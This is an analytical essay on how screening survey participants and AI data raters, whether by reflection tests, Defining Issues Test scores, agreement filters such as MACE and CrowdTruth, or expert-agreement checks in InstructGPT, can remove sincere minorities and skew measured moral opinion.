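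A rough calculation shows what it would mean for a filter. Suppose that belief and reflection both follow bell curves and are jointly normal, that the correlation of −0.18 holds among the people surveyed, and that "believers" are the more religious half of the sample. If researchers keep the half with the higher reflection scores, then with r as the correlation:

believers' share after filtering = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

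This lowers the believers' share from 50% to 44%. If the researchers keep only the top 17%, roughly the share of Frederick's participants who got everything right, it falls to about 39%. Suppose that 80% of believers and 20% of the others approve of some practice, and that passing is unrelated to approval within each group. Measured approval would then fall from 50% to 46.5% with the lenient cutoff and 43.6% with the strict one. The real shifts might be slightly larger, because a test with only four possible scores tends to weaken the measured correlation.

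In many countries, however, the shift might be close to zero. Will Gervais and colleagues gave the test to 3,461 people in 13 countries and reported in 2018 that the link with disbelief was weak and variable. It was robust in the pooled data but in only three of the countries. A researcher therefore cannot apply a correction based on the American pattern to every country.

### Which moral view gains from a reflection filter

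The calculation assumed that believers who pass the test have the same moral views as believers who fail it. A 2019 paper by Nick Byrd and Paul Conway gives a reason to doubt this. They studied dilemmas in which harming someone prevents a greater harm. A person who refuses may strongly oppose causing harm or may care little about the number of lives saved, and a single answer doesn't show which. Byrd and Conway therefore used process dissociation, which pairs each dilemma with a version in which the harm does not produce a better outcome.

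Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject the harm in the second version but accept it in the first. Someone who opposes the harm as such will reject it in both. From the share of each version that a person rejects, researchers calculate two scores:

utilitarian score U = rejections when the harm does no good overall − rejections when it does

deontological score D = rejections when the harm does good overall / (1 − U)

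For example, a person who rejects 90% of the harms that do no good and 60% of the harms that do good has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. She cares somewhat about outcomes and strongly opposes harm.

People who did well on arithmetic puzzles like the bat and ball had higher utilitarian scores but no difference in deontological scores, while people who did well on logic puzzles scored higher on both. Selecting people by their arithmetic answers would therefore leave a sample more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Selecting by logic answers would leave a sample with stronger utilitarian and deontological tendencies, which favor opposite choices in such cases. Either kind of puzzle could reasonably be used to measure reflection, so the effect of a reflection filter would depend on which one was chosen.

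### How the Defining Issues Test scores moral reasons

James Rest and colleagues first published the Defining Issues Test in 1974. They based it on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops in stages. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes a revised version with five dilemmas. In one, a man in an Indian village considers stealing food from a rich neighbour's hoard to feed his starving family.

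Respondents first say whether he should steal. They then rate the importance of twelve questions that someone might ask about the case, and rank the four most important. Most of the questions reflect one of three ways of thinking:

- **Personal interest**: whether the man is brave enough to risk getting caught.
- **Maintaining norms**: whether people should uphold the community's laws.
- **Postconventional**: what values should form the basis of social cooperation.

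In Rest's theory, people develop from the first of these towards the last. Postconventional thinkers judge laws and customs by ideals that a whole society could share and that are open to debate.

The P score measures how highly a respondent ranks postconventional questions. A question ranked first earns 4 points, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1, and P is the percentage of all available points that go to postconventional questions. Someone who ranks such questions first and third in the famine story gets 6 of its 10 points. The newer N2 score starts from nearly the same figure and adds a measure of how far the respondent rates postconventional questions above personal-interest ones, so respondents also get credit for rejecting simpler reasons.

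Rawls ruled out selecting judges by their verdicts or by their principles. A researcher who kept only high scorers would be selecting them by their principles, because the score depends on which principles people consider important. The test does not select people by their verdicts, since whether the respondent would steal the food does not affect either score.

### Education as part of the standard

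Rest and colleagues tested 200 people at four levels of education. The second column below was calculated separately and is not from their paper. It shows the share of each group that would pass a cutoff of 38, close to the average for the whole sample, if scores in each group followed a bell curve.

| | Average N2 score | Would pass a cutoff of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade (about 14 years old) | 20.5 | 4% |
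| New college students | 30.6 | 30% |
| Final-year college students | 40.4 | 57% |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.3 | 91% |

A gap between educational groups is a side effect of the Cognitive Reflection Test, but it is partly what the designers of the Defining Issues Test were looking for. Rest and colleagues call the difference between age and education groups their "chief check" on whether the test measures progress in moral thinking, and they report that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores in mixed samples. A better version of the test therefore probably wouldn't close the gap.

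Supporters of the test have evidence that it does more than favor educated people. A review of a dozen studies found large gains in scores between the first and last years of college, and a ten-year study also found gains among people who had not attended college. Scores predicted views on civil liberties even after the researchers controlled for education. If moral thinking improves with age and study, a good test should show it. But a survey of a whole population should still include the views of people who left school early.

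### Checks that discard whole answer sheets

The Defining Issues Test has its own filters. Before calculating scores, researchers discard answer sheets that look unreliable. Rest and colleagues describe four problems: random answers, too many blanks, giving nearly every question the same rating, and choosing questions because they sound impressive.

To catch the last problem, the researchers planted questions that sound lofty but mean nothing, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" in the famine story. If a respondent ranks such questions too highly, the researchers discard the whole answer sheet. Under the original rule, they did so if the respondent put a meaningless question first in two stories. It is hard to imagine a moral conviction that would lead someone to do this, so the check is safer for dissenters than the astrology item. It may still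 exclude poor readers who assume that a difficult sentence must be important.

Most of the exclusions came from a consistency check that compares ratings with rankings. A respondent who ranks one question as most important should not rate another higher. Rest and colleagues acknowledge that serious participants sometimes break this rule because they change their minds as they meet new considerations. The check is meant to protect a measure of moral thinking, but it can remove people because they reconsidered their answers.

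The original checks removed 23% of the 200 participants, including 58% of the ninth graders but only 8% of the graduate and professional students. This reduced the ninth graders' share of the sample from 23.5% to about 13% and raised the graduate and professional students' share from 26.5% to about 32%.

Rest and colleagues then loosened the checks. They created fake answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others by filling in bubbles to draw shapes such as Christmas trees. By trial and error, they looked for cutoffs that would catch these sheets but keep most real ones. The new checks removed only 4% of participants overall and 11% of ninth graders. The test's correlations with education and political views became stronger, even though the participants were less carefully screened. Rest and colleagues suggest that the old checks had removed so many low scorers that the remaining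 participants were too similar.

The younger students may well have been more careless, but a filter that catches fabricated random answer sheets and keeps 89% of these students is clearly better than one that keeps 42%. Testing a filter on fake answers shows whether it catches the noise it was designed for, but not how many of the real people it removed were sincere.

Similar exclusions in an earlier study affected older people. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, sent questionnaires to members of a conservative Baptist church and a liberal United Church of Christ congregation in Minnesota. They dropped anyone who had skipped even one measure or failed the test's checks. They kept about 57% of the returned questionnaires from each church, but most of the people they dropped were over 60. The researchers assumed that these people had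 found the materials difficult.

### The charge of political and religious bias

In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone argued that moral reasoning as the test measures it and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". They had students take the test twice, once as themselves and once as they imagined a radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals. Pretending to be someone else should not have helped if the scores measured a level of thinking these students had not reached, but it would help if they already understood the "advanced" reasons and disagreed about their importance. A defender of the test could reply that students can guess which phrases a radical would like without being able to use those phrases in their own reasoning.

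The two Minnesota congregations show how such a difference could affect a filter. The Baptists had an average P score of 32.4, compared with 41.7 in the liberal church, and they put more weight on maintaining norms. The Baptists were better educated, so less schooling cannot explain the difference. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, about 34% of the Baptists and 62% of the liberal congregation would pass a cutoff of 37. In a sample drawn equally from both, the filter would reduce the Baptists' share from 50% to about 36%.

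Narvaez and colleagues chose these churches because they expected them to disagree, so the gap is larger than it would be among Christians in general. Among the 200 people in the study of the revised test, the correlation between N2 and literal Christian belief was only −0.10. By the same formula, keeping the better-scoring half would reduce the more literal believers' share from 50% to about 47%. The effect may be concentrated among the strictest believers. A review, *The Relation between Conservative Religious Ideology and Principled Moral Reasoning* (1991), found that extremely conservative religious people tended to score below average, while moderately conservative and liberal ones did not.

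Religious belief can directly lower a person's score on one dilemma. A doctor must decide whether to give a suffering patient a fatal dose of a painkiller, and one of the twelve considerations is that only God should decide when a person dies. Some researchers use answers to this item as a measure of religious orthodoxy. The item does not count as postconventional, so a believer who ranks it first can earn at most 6 of the 10 points for that story. On the five-story test, this choice lowers the highest possible P score from 100 to 92. The same conviction leads some people in health surveys to refuse to trade away years of life.

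Supporters of the test deny that it only measures liberalism. Narvaez and colleagues define postconventional thinking broadly enough to include communitarian philosophers, who stress shared traditions, as well as liberals. They also say they expect some link with politics, because people who start to judge institutions by ideals often become less willing to defer to authority. In the combined sample from both churches, P scores helped predict opinions on civil liberties even after the researchers allowed for political identity and literal religious belief. Together, the three measures explained 62% of the variation in those opinions, compared with 27% for church membership alone.

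This is good evidence that the test measures something beyond a political label, but weaker evidence that it measures maturity. The researchers measured politics by asking people to place themselves on a single five-point scale from liberal to conservative, which misses a great deal. The opinions they were predicting included attitudes to abortion, gay rights and religion in public schools. A test that picked up the parts of a liberal outlook missed by the scale would also have improved the prediction.

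### Looking for biased items

In 1992, Scott Richards and Mark Davison examined whether particular items work differently for conservative religious people, rather than comparing average scores. Richards had already argued in his 1988 dissertation that some items were biased against the orthodox. In *Macromorality and Mormons*, Winder (2009) found statistically significant bias in the revised test as well, but it had less practical importance. He also concluded that the items meant to measure respect for norms seem to measure something else. If so, a low score may not mean that an orthodox believer is still at the stage of following rules.

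Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, studied about 1,340 students at a public university in the southern United States and found no item bias large enough to matter. The students took a shorter test with three dilemmas and eight questions per dilemma. For each question, they chose among a personal-interest reason, a norm-based reason and a postconventional one. The P score was the percentage of the 24 answers that were postconventional.

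Han tested for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. The analysis assumed that an underlying tendency towards postconventional reasoning influences a person's answers. It then imposed increasingly strict conditions:

1. The answers group together in the same pattern everywhere.
2. Each answer is equally closely linked to the underlying tendency in every group.
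3. People with the same tendency are equally likely to choose the postconventional answer, whichever group they belong to.
4. The answers contain the same amount of random variation in each group.

The short test met all four conditions across gender, political affiliation and religious affiliation. This is evidence against one version of the bias charge, that Evangelicals avoided a few items because of their wording but otherwise reasoned like everyone else. The analysis had a good chance of detecting such a pattern. Crone and Laham (2023) found that kind of problem in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where one purity item acted as a stand-in for being religious and distorted comparisons between religious and nonreligious people.

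But measurement invariance cannot show that a scoring rule is fair. A test of "maturity" could give a point each time someone prefers a secular reason to a religious one. It could meet all four conditions, because the total would reflect the same preference in every group. Believers would still score lower, and nothing in the analysis would show that preferring secular reasons is more mature. Han likewise coded every answer as postconventional or not before the analysis, so the analysis could not test whether postconventional reasons deserve more credit.

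The method finds a biased item by comparing it with the other items, so it tends to miss bias that affects every item in the same way. If religious conviction reduced people's likelihood of choosing the postconventional answer equally on all 24 questions, no item would stand out, and the analysis would attribute the lower scores to a weaker tendency towards postconventional reasoning.

Han's method needs large groups, so Han compared only those with at least 100 members: Catholics, Evangelical and other Protestants, people who called themselves spiritual but not religious, and a mixed "other" group. This left out 62 agnostics, 39 atheists, 22 Jews and 5 Muslims. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the test works the same way for religious people and atheists. Han notes that the longer versions need testing as well.

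### An average link of zero

In *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning* (2019), Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues combined studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Across 15 studies with 3,441 participants, the average correlation between scores and religiosity was 0.00. The correlation with political orientation was −0.07, with conservatives scoring slightly lower. Rest and colleagues had reported far stronger correlations with political orientation, of 0.40 to 0.60, from earlier research. The correlation with academic ability was 0.24. Based on these averages, a filter that used the test would remove academically weaker people more reliably than religious or conservative people.

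The average of zero for religion offers limited reassurance because the studies measured very different things. One used a 150-question quiz about the Bible, another compared students at religious and secular schools, and others asked about church attendance, strength of commitment or literal belief. Results also varied a great deal between studies. The average could be zero even if strict believers score lower and people with a searching, undogmatic faith score higher.

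Some of the scales also ran in opposite directions. A low number meant strong orthodoxy on the item about God and death, while a high number meant strong religiosity on most other scales. The researchers' description of their method does not mention reversing any scales, and if they did not, real links could have cancelled out. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that religious people as a whole score lower, but it is a poor guide to how a cutoff would affect a particular congregation.

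### Asking for an acceptable reason

Researchers can also test reflection more directly by asking people to justify their judgments and dropping those who cannot. This goes further than Rawls, who wanted considered judgments to be intuitive and not worked out from principles. It also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Rest and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions over interviews partly for this reason. They compare moral judgment to grammar, which a three-year-old can use without being able to state its rules, and argue that interviews give people no credit for what they understand but cannot put into words.

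Deciding which reasons to accept is harder. A 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias shows how much this decision matters. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. In each city, half the participants had high social status and half had low, and both groups included adults and children. The high-status adults were college students.

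The interviewers told stories about offensive or disrespectful acts, written so that nobody was harmed. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and uses it to clean her bathroom. In another, a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, why, whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also asked whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was the custom. Someone who thinks it is wrong even there is treating it as a moral matter rather than a local convention.

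Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. Social class often made more difference than nationality, so wealthy Brazilians could resemble wealthy Americans more than poorer Brazilians. Among those who condemned the acts, being bothered by an act predicted the judgment better than believing it had hurt someone.

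Suppose a researcher accepts a condemnation only if the participant can point to harm, and that 40 of 100 participants think cleaning a bathroom with the flag is fine while 60 think it is wrong. Of those 60, 20 say it hurts someone and 40 say it is disgusting or shows contempt for the country. The filter removes these 40, so condemnation falls from 60% to 33% (20 of the remaining 60) without anyone changing their mind. In a sample like Haidt's, the people removed would be mostly poorer and disproportionately Brazilian, and many of them would have understood the story.

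The filter might also keep the wrong people. In a later book, Haidt reports that participants claimed someone had been harmed in 38% of their responses to such stories. Some suggested that the family might get sick from the dog meat. If these were excuses made up after the fact, the filter would keep people who guessed which reasons the researcher wanted and remove those who honestly said that nobody was hurt. But some participants may not have believed the stories. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people who read a similar story about consensual incest doubted that the incest was as harmless as described.

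There is a serious case for requiring that an act cause harm before a government outlaws it. People have used disgust to justify banning interracial marriage and punishing homosexuality, and a citizen who faces punishment can reasonably ask for a better reason than other people's revulsion. John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. His principle limits what a majority may do with its moral judgments, but it doesn't justify recording that the majority does not hold them.

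It is also an unusual principle to treat as a minimum standard of good reasoning. In the study's most shocking story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Haidt later wrote that students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only one of the twelve groups with a majority who would tolerate this. They were about as likely as other groups to say the acts in the stories would bother them, but they more often set that feeling aside because nobody was hurt. Haidt was a graduate student at the same university when he ran the study.

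## Removing AI data raters who disagree with the majority

AI developers pay people to judge whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's reply is safe, and use the answers to train and test their systems. Some raters click through without reading to earn money faster. No one can prove whether a comment is offensive, so developers often look for careless raters by running an agreement check, in which software scores how closely each rater's answers match the others'. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that filtering raters by their answers alone remains common, even though developers could also use attention checks or working times.

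### Estimating the answers and the raters together

Much of this software builds on a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Someone who knew the right answers could count each rater's mistakes, and someone who knew each rater's error rate could work out the most probable answers. The Dawid-Skene method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
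2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, such as saying "yes" when the truth is "no".
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters who made fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

In a simplified version for yes-or-no items, each rater has a single accuracy a, and her answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by a/(1 − a). This factor is 19 for a rater who is right 95% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. For a rater who is right half the time, it is 1, so her answer has no effect.

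Removing raters who often disagree with the majority makes sense when each item has one true answer and raters make their mistakes independently. If several doctors check the same X-rays for fractures, each bone is either broken or not, and a doctor who often disagrees with the rest is probably less accurate.

Suppose ten raters judge whether comments are offensive. Six of them share a view of what counts as offensive and match the majority label 95% of the time. The other four share a different view and match it 60% of the time. On one comment, the six say "no" and the four say "yes". The software starts with even odds that the comment is inoffensive, multiplies them by 19 six times and divides them by 1.5 four times, which gives odds of about 9.3 million to one.

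The raters split six to four, but the formula treats the six answers as independent observations of a single fact, when they may express one shared opinion. The minority's view has almost no influence on the label, even though the software has not removed any raters.

### A sincere minority and a rater who always clicks "no"

A simple threshold on agreement can remove sincere raters while keeping careless ones. Suppose raters are asked whether each of 20 comments is offensive, and the majority answers "no" for 15 and "yes" for 5. Raters in a sincere minority disagree with the majority on 8 comments, so they match it on 12, or 60%. A careless rater who clicks "no" every time matches it on 15, or 75%. If the developer requires 70% agreement, the filter removes the whole minority and keeps the careless rater. Someone who clicks at random will match only 10 answers on average, but has about a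 one in four chance of matching at least as many as the minority does.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for matches that arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement comes from how often each rater gives each answer. A rater who always says "no" would match the majority 75% of the time by chance, so her kappa would be 0.

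Dirk Hovy and colleagues took another approach in 2013 with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model that assumes a rater either gives the true answer to an item or spams. Spamming means choosing an answer by a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always clicking "no". A rater's competence, θ, is the probability that she gives the true answer. The software estimates the true answers and each rater's competence and habit from the raters' answers alone. The model has no category for a rater who reads an item carefully and reaches a different view.

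For yes-or-no items, a short calculation shows what competence measures. Let h be the chance that a rater says "no" when spamming. She says "no" with probability θ + (1 − θ)h when the truth is "no", and with probability (1 − θ)h when the truth is "yes". Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ:

competence = share of "no" answers when the truth is "no" − share of "no" answers when the truth is "yes"

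If the difference is negative, the estimate is 0. The table applies these measures to the example, taking the majority's answers as correct and assuming that all majority raters give the same answers.

| | Matches majority | Cohen's kappa | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority rater who finds 8 more comments offensive | 60% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Minority rater who finds 4 more offensive and accepts 4 that the majority does not | 60% | −0.07 | 0 |
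| Always clicks "no" | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks at random (average) | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Kappa and MACE both protect a minority rater who is merely stricter than the majority, but not one who takes offence at different things, as someone from another culture might. Such a rater scores no better than people who never read the comments. The full Dawid-Skene method treats each of her answers as weak evidence for the opposite answer, because she says "yes" to 20% of the comments that the majority finds offensive and 27% of those it does not.

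Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty introduced CrowdTruth in 2014 to account for ambiguous items, on which careful people can disagree. The software calculates a rater's "worker quality score" by multiplying two measures. The first is how similar the rater's answers are to those of each of the other raters individually, and the second is how similar they are to everyone else's answers combined. Both give less weight to ambiguous items, and the first also gives less weight to comparisons with low-scoring raters. Each score depends on the others, so the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

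CrowdTruth penalizes raters in a small minority more than those in a large one. If six of ten raters answer "no" to an item and four answer "yes", each "yes" has a similarity of 0.45 to the other nine answers combined. If nine answer "no", the lone "yes" gets 0, and the item counts for more because it looks unambiguous. CrowdTruth also does not correct for chance agreement, so a rater who always clicks the most common answer can score well.

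### Testing the filters on known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues tested CrowdTruth, MACE and Cohen's kappa on datasets in which other researchers had already marked some raters as spammers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two. Most of the others had no record of who the spammers were, no longer included the spammers' answers, or had only one rater removed.

The first dataset, DICES-350 (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023), contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. Most datasets of this kind have three to five ratings per conversation, but here 123 Americans each rated all 350 on 16 safety questions. A rater who raised any safety concern about a conversation counts as having rated it unsafe. The researchers marked 19 raters (15%) as unreliable. The second dataset was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon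 Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, answered 16 questions about their experiences and opinions of the work. Its creators marked 40 of them (19%) as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues used each method to rank the raters from most to least reliable. For Cohen's kappa, they averaged the scores from all of a rater's pairings. They then removed more and more raters from the bottom of each list and compared the results with removing raters at random.

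A decision counted as correct if the method removed a marked spammer or kept anyone else. Removing nobody is therefore correct for 85% of raters in DICES-350 and 81% in the Mechanical Turk survey. A filter can beat that only if more than half of the people it removes are marked spammers. On the survey, no method did this at any cutoff, so at least half of the people each method removed were people the survey's creators had considered genuine.

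MACE and Cohen's kappa did better on DICES-350, where using either to remove fewer than 10% of raters worked better than keeping everyone. Both did best when they removed 2% to 4% of raters, or about three to five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 marked spammers in the data. As CrowdTruth removed more raters, it soon did worse than keeping everyone.

Accuracy alone does not show how filtering changes the ratings, so Fleisig and colleagues also measured how far the filtered average for each item was from the unmarked raters' average, which they treated as correct. They conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters is safest, because the error grew with every method beyond that point. On the survey, the error changed little below 5% and then rose. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. A developer who removed the lowest-scoring 15% of DICES raters,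 knowing that 15% were spammers, would have gone well past the 5% limit.

The filters also made the remaining raters look more united. Entropy measures how mixed the answers to an item are, from zero when everyone agrees to a maximum when the answers are spread evenly over the options. All three filters generally lowered entropy, CrowdTruth most of all, while removing raters at random did not.

### Spammers who are too consistent

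Fleisig and colleagues traced the poor results partly to the mistaken assumption that spammers answer randomly. They calculated the entropy of each rater's own answers, which is low for someone who nearly always gives the same answer. Most raters marked as spammers fell within the normal range for genuine raters on this measure and on the MACE and CrowdTruth scores. The few who stood out had very low entropy, so their answers were less random than those of genuine raters.

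An experiment with artificial spammers supported this explanation. When the spammers clicked at random, all three methods detected them well. When they always chose the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa did worse than removing nobody. The result for kappa is surprising because a rater who never varies scores zero in the 20-comment example. This may be because kappa is undefined when two raters both give the same answer every time, so the result depends on how the software handles such pairs.

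MACE caught all of these fixed spammers in DICES-350 but did badly on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it matched the estimated truth on almost every question and looked highly competent.

The spam marks are uncertain because no rater admitted to spamming. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed DICES-350 together with an earlier set of conversations. They added a third warning sign, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, and inspected the answers by hand before removing anyone.

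The reviewers treated disagreement as one sign of a spammer, which should have given agreement-based filters an advantage, yet the filters still did poorly. The reviewers' criteria also partly explain why the spammers they identified were consistent, because someone who clicked at random at a normal pace may have passed as genuine. The evidence that agreement filters miss consistent spammers is therefore stronger than the evidence that most spammers are consistent.

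### Who disagrees and who is removed

Fleisig and colleagues measured how much variety the answers lost, but did not show whether the filters removed some demographic groups more than others. Comparing the published counts before and after removal gives the losses by group for the original quality checks on DICES-350.

| | Raters | Removed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 92% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 77% |
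| Asian | 26 | 5 | 81% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 79% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 100% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 81% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 83% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 88% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 78% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 87% |

The checks removed more men than women, which raised women's share of the raters from 50% to 55%. The pass rates of Black and White raters were close, and no Latine rater failed. With only 19 removals, these figures are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the checks removed ethnic minorities as a whole more often. The demographic questionnaire did not cover religion or politics, so the number of devout or conservative raters removed is unknown.

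An agreement check can still disadvantage a minority whose members judge some items differently. In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. They suggest that generations of racial violence against Black Americans explain the difference.

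Overall, 61 of the 104 remaining raters called the conversation unsafe, so most Black raters were in the majority. That depended on the pool's makeup, which the researchers had deliberately made diverse. If 80 White and 20 Black raters had answered at the same rates, only about 43 of the 100 would have called the conversation unsafe. An agreement check would then have marked "unsafe" answers as mistakes, including those from 70% of the Black raters.

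Differences like this do not appear on every item. Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between most ethnic groups when they held other traits constant, but combinations of traits mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call one unsafe. A filter that looks neutral on average could therefore remove people from different groups depending on which conversations the developer includes.

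Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that developers confuse statistical bias with prejudice. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If she belongs to the group that a comment attacks, she may understand it better than the other raters, and the average may be the prejudiced answer. The paper also cites earlier research in which majority labels disproportionately matched those of white raters.

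### Comparing agreement within and between groups

If raters disagree because they are careless, members of a group should agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to check this. It measures agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It then measures agreement between members and outsiders in a similar way and divides the first figure by the second.

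A ratio near 1 suggests that group membership is barely related to the answers, while a higher ratio suggests that members share a view that others do not. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and check how often a random group scores as high. Developers can use this test to learn whether an agreement filter is likely to affect a particular group, but it does not protect a rater who disagrees with her own group.

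*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) used these measures to study how a CrowdTruth filter affects raters from different American political groups. The filter removed every rater whose quality score was below 0.1. In a dataset of comments on cable news videos, it removed 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 Independents. In a dataset of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it removed 3 Democrats, 12 Republicans and 2 Independents. These are counts, not rates, so the filter may have removed more Republicans from the second dataset simply because more of its raters were Republican.

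The filter changed what that dataset seemed to show about Republicans. Before filtering, they agreed with each other less (0.185) than Democrats (0.283) or Independents (0.292) did, and less than they agreed with outsiders. After filtering, their agreement with each other was 0.307, slightly above that of both other groups and higher than their agreement with outsiders.

The picture after filtering is more accurate if the 12 Republicans were careless, but if they were sincere, the filter hid a real division within the group. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that CrowdTruth is "designed to dissolve disagreements", so higher agreement after filtering is not evidence that the data improved. They also caution against treating their p-values as firm evidence of statistical significance.

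A developer who filters out some raters cannot easily learn their views by asking the remaining raters to guess them. In the cable news data, raters also predicted what members of other political groups would find offensive. Pandita and colleagues compared the most common prediction for each comment with the target group's most common answer, again on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When predicting for Republicans, independents scored 0.35 and Democrats scored 0.25.

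### Allowing more than one true answer

A model can instead allow different groups to have different answers. Anthropologists have long used cultural consensus theory, a relative of the Dawid-Skene method, to work out a community's shared beliefs from its members' answers. Like MACE, the original version assumes a single answer key. In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended it to several keys. Their model groups respondents by their answers, estimates a key for each group, and judges each person's competence against their own group's key. In the 20-comment example, the model could give the minority its own key. Minority raters would then match that key nearly all the time, compared with 60% of the time for the majority's key.

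A multi-culture model of this kind needs enough people who share a view and have answered many of the same questions. With the usual three to five raters per item, a small minority may never form a recognisable group. If a pool includes only one devout Catholic, no one else shares her answer key, and the model still scores her as incompetent.

These models can also classify careless raters as a cultural group. People who click "no" on every item agree with each other perfectly, so the software could assign them their own answer key and rate them as highly competent. The recognisable spammers in DICES-350 behaved much like this. Raters who misread the instructions in the same way could also form a group. Even when the groups are genuine, the developer has to decide which key a chatbot should follow, or how to combine them.

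Other researchers avoid sorting people into groups. They train a model to predict each rater's answers separately, or to predict the distribution of answers instead of a single label. This keeps lone dissenters in the data, but also spammers. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) warn that such approaches will see limited use until researchers can maintain data quality without discarding disagreement. They add that in most of this work, researchers still judge models by how well they reproduce the majority's answers, which undercuts the reason for keeping the other answers.

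Some quality checks do not depend on agreement between raters. The same paper lists response time, consistency of answers to similar questions, training before the task, and control items, which work like bogus items. Control items would catch someone who always clicks "no" if the right answer to some of them is "yes". But a sincere rater can also fail them, as could happen with the astrology question.

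## Developers' judgments as the standard for choosing raters

A developer can check whether raters agree with the developer, rather than with each other. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of methods for training chatbots on human judgments, lists both checks as standard and explains that developers compare raters with experts and keep only those who closely agree with the experts. When the task is to judge offence or harm, the researchers building the system may act as the experts.

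### How OpenAI screened its raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters wrote example replies to some prompts and, for others, ranked between four and nine replies that the system had produced. The researchers then trained a second system, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, and trained InstructGPT to write replies that the reward model would score highly.

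The reward model gives each reply a score. If a share p of raters prefer reply A to reply B, then ideally:

score of A − score of B = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The difference between A's score and B's is positive when most raters prefer A and negative when most prefer B. Suppose 45% of applicants prefer A, but 55% of those who pass a screening test do. This filter would shift a survey result by ten points. In training, it would change the difference in scores from −0.2 to +0.2, so the system would learn to favor A instead of B. OpenAI limited how far training could move the system from its starting point, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

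OpenAI recruited candidates through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. It assessed them in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers had labelled the same text and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
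- Candidates ranked replies by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They treated these as soft cutoffs, made the final choice subjectively, and hired about 40 people.

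A 75% cutoff is good at removing careless candidates. On a test with 40 yes-or-no items, someone who guessed would have about a 1 in 900 chance of reaching it. The cutoff also leaves some room for dissent. A Catholic candidate who flagged jokes about the Virgin Mary that the researchers consider harmless, but agreed with them about everything else, would fail only if such jokes made up more than a quarter of the test. However, the cutoff is demanding for rankings. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

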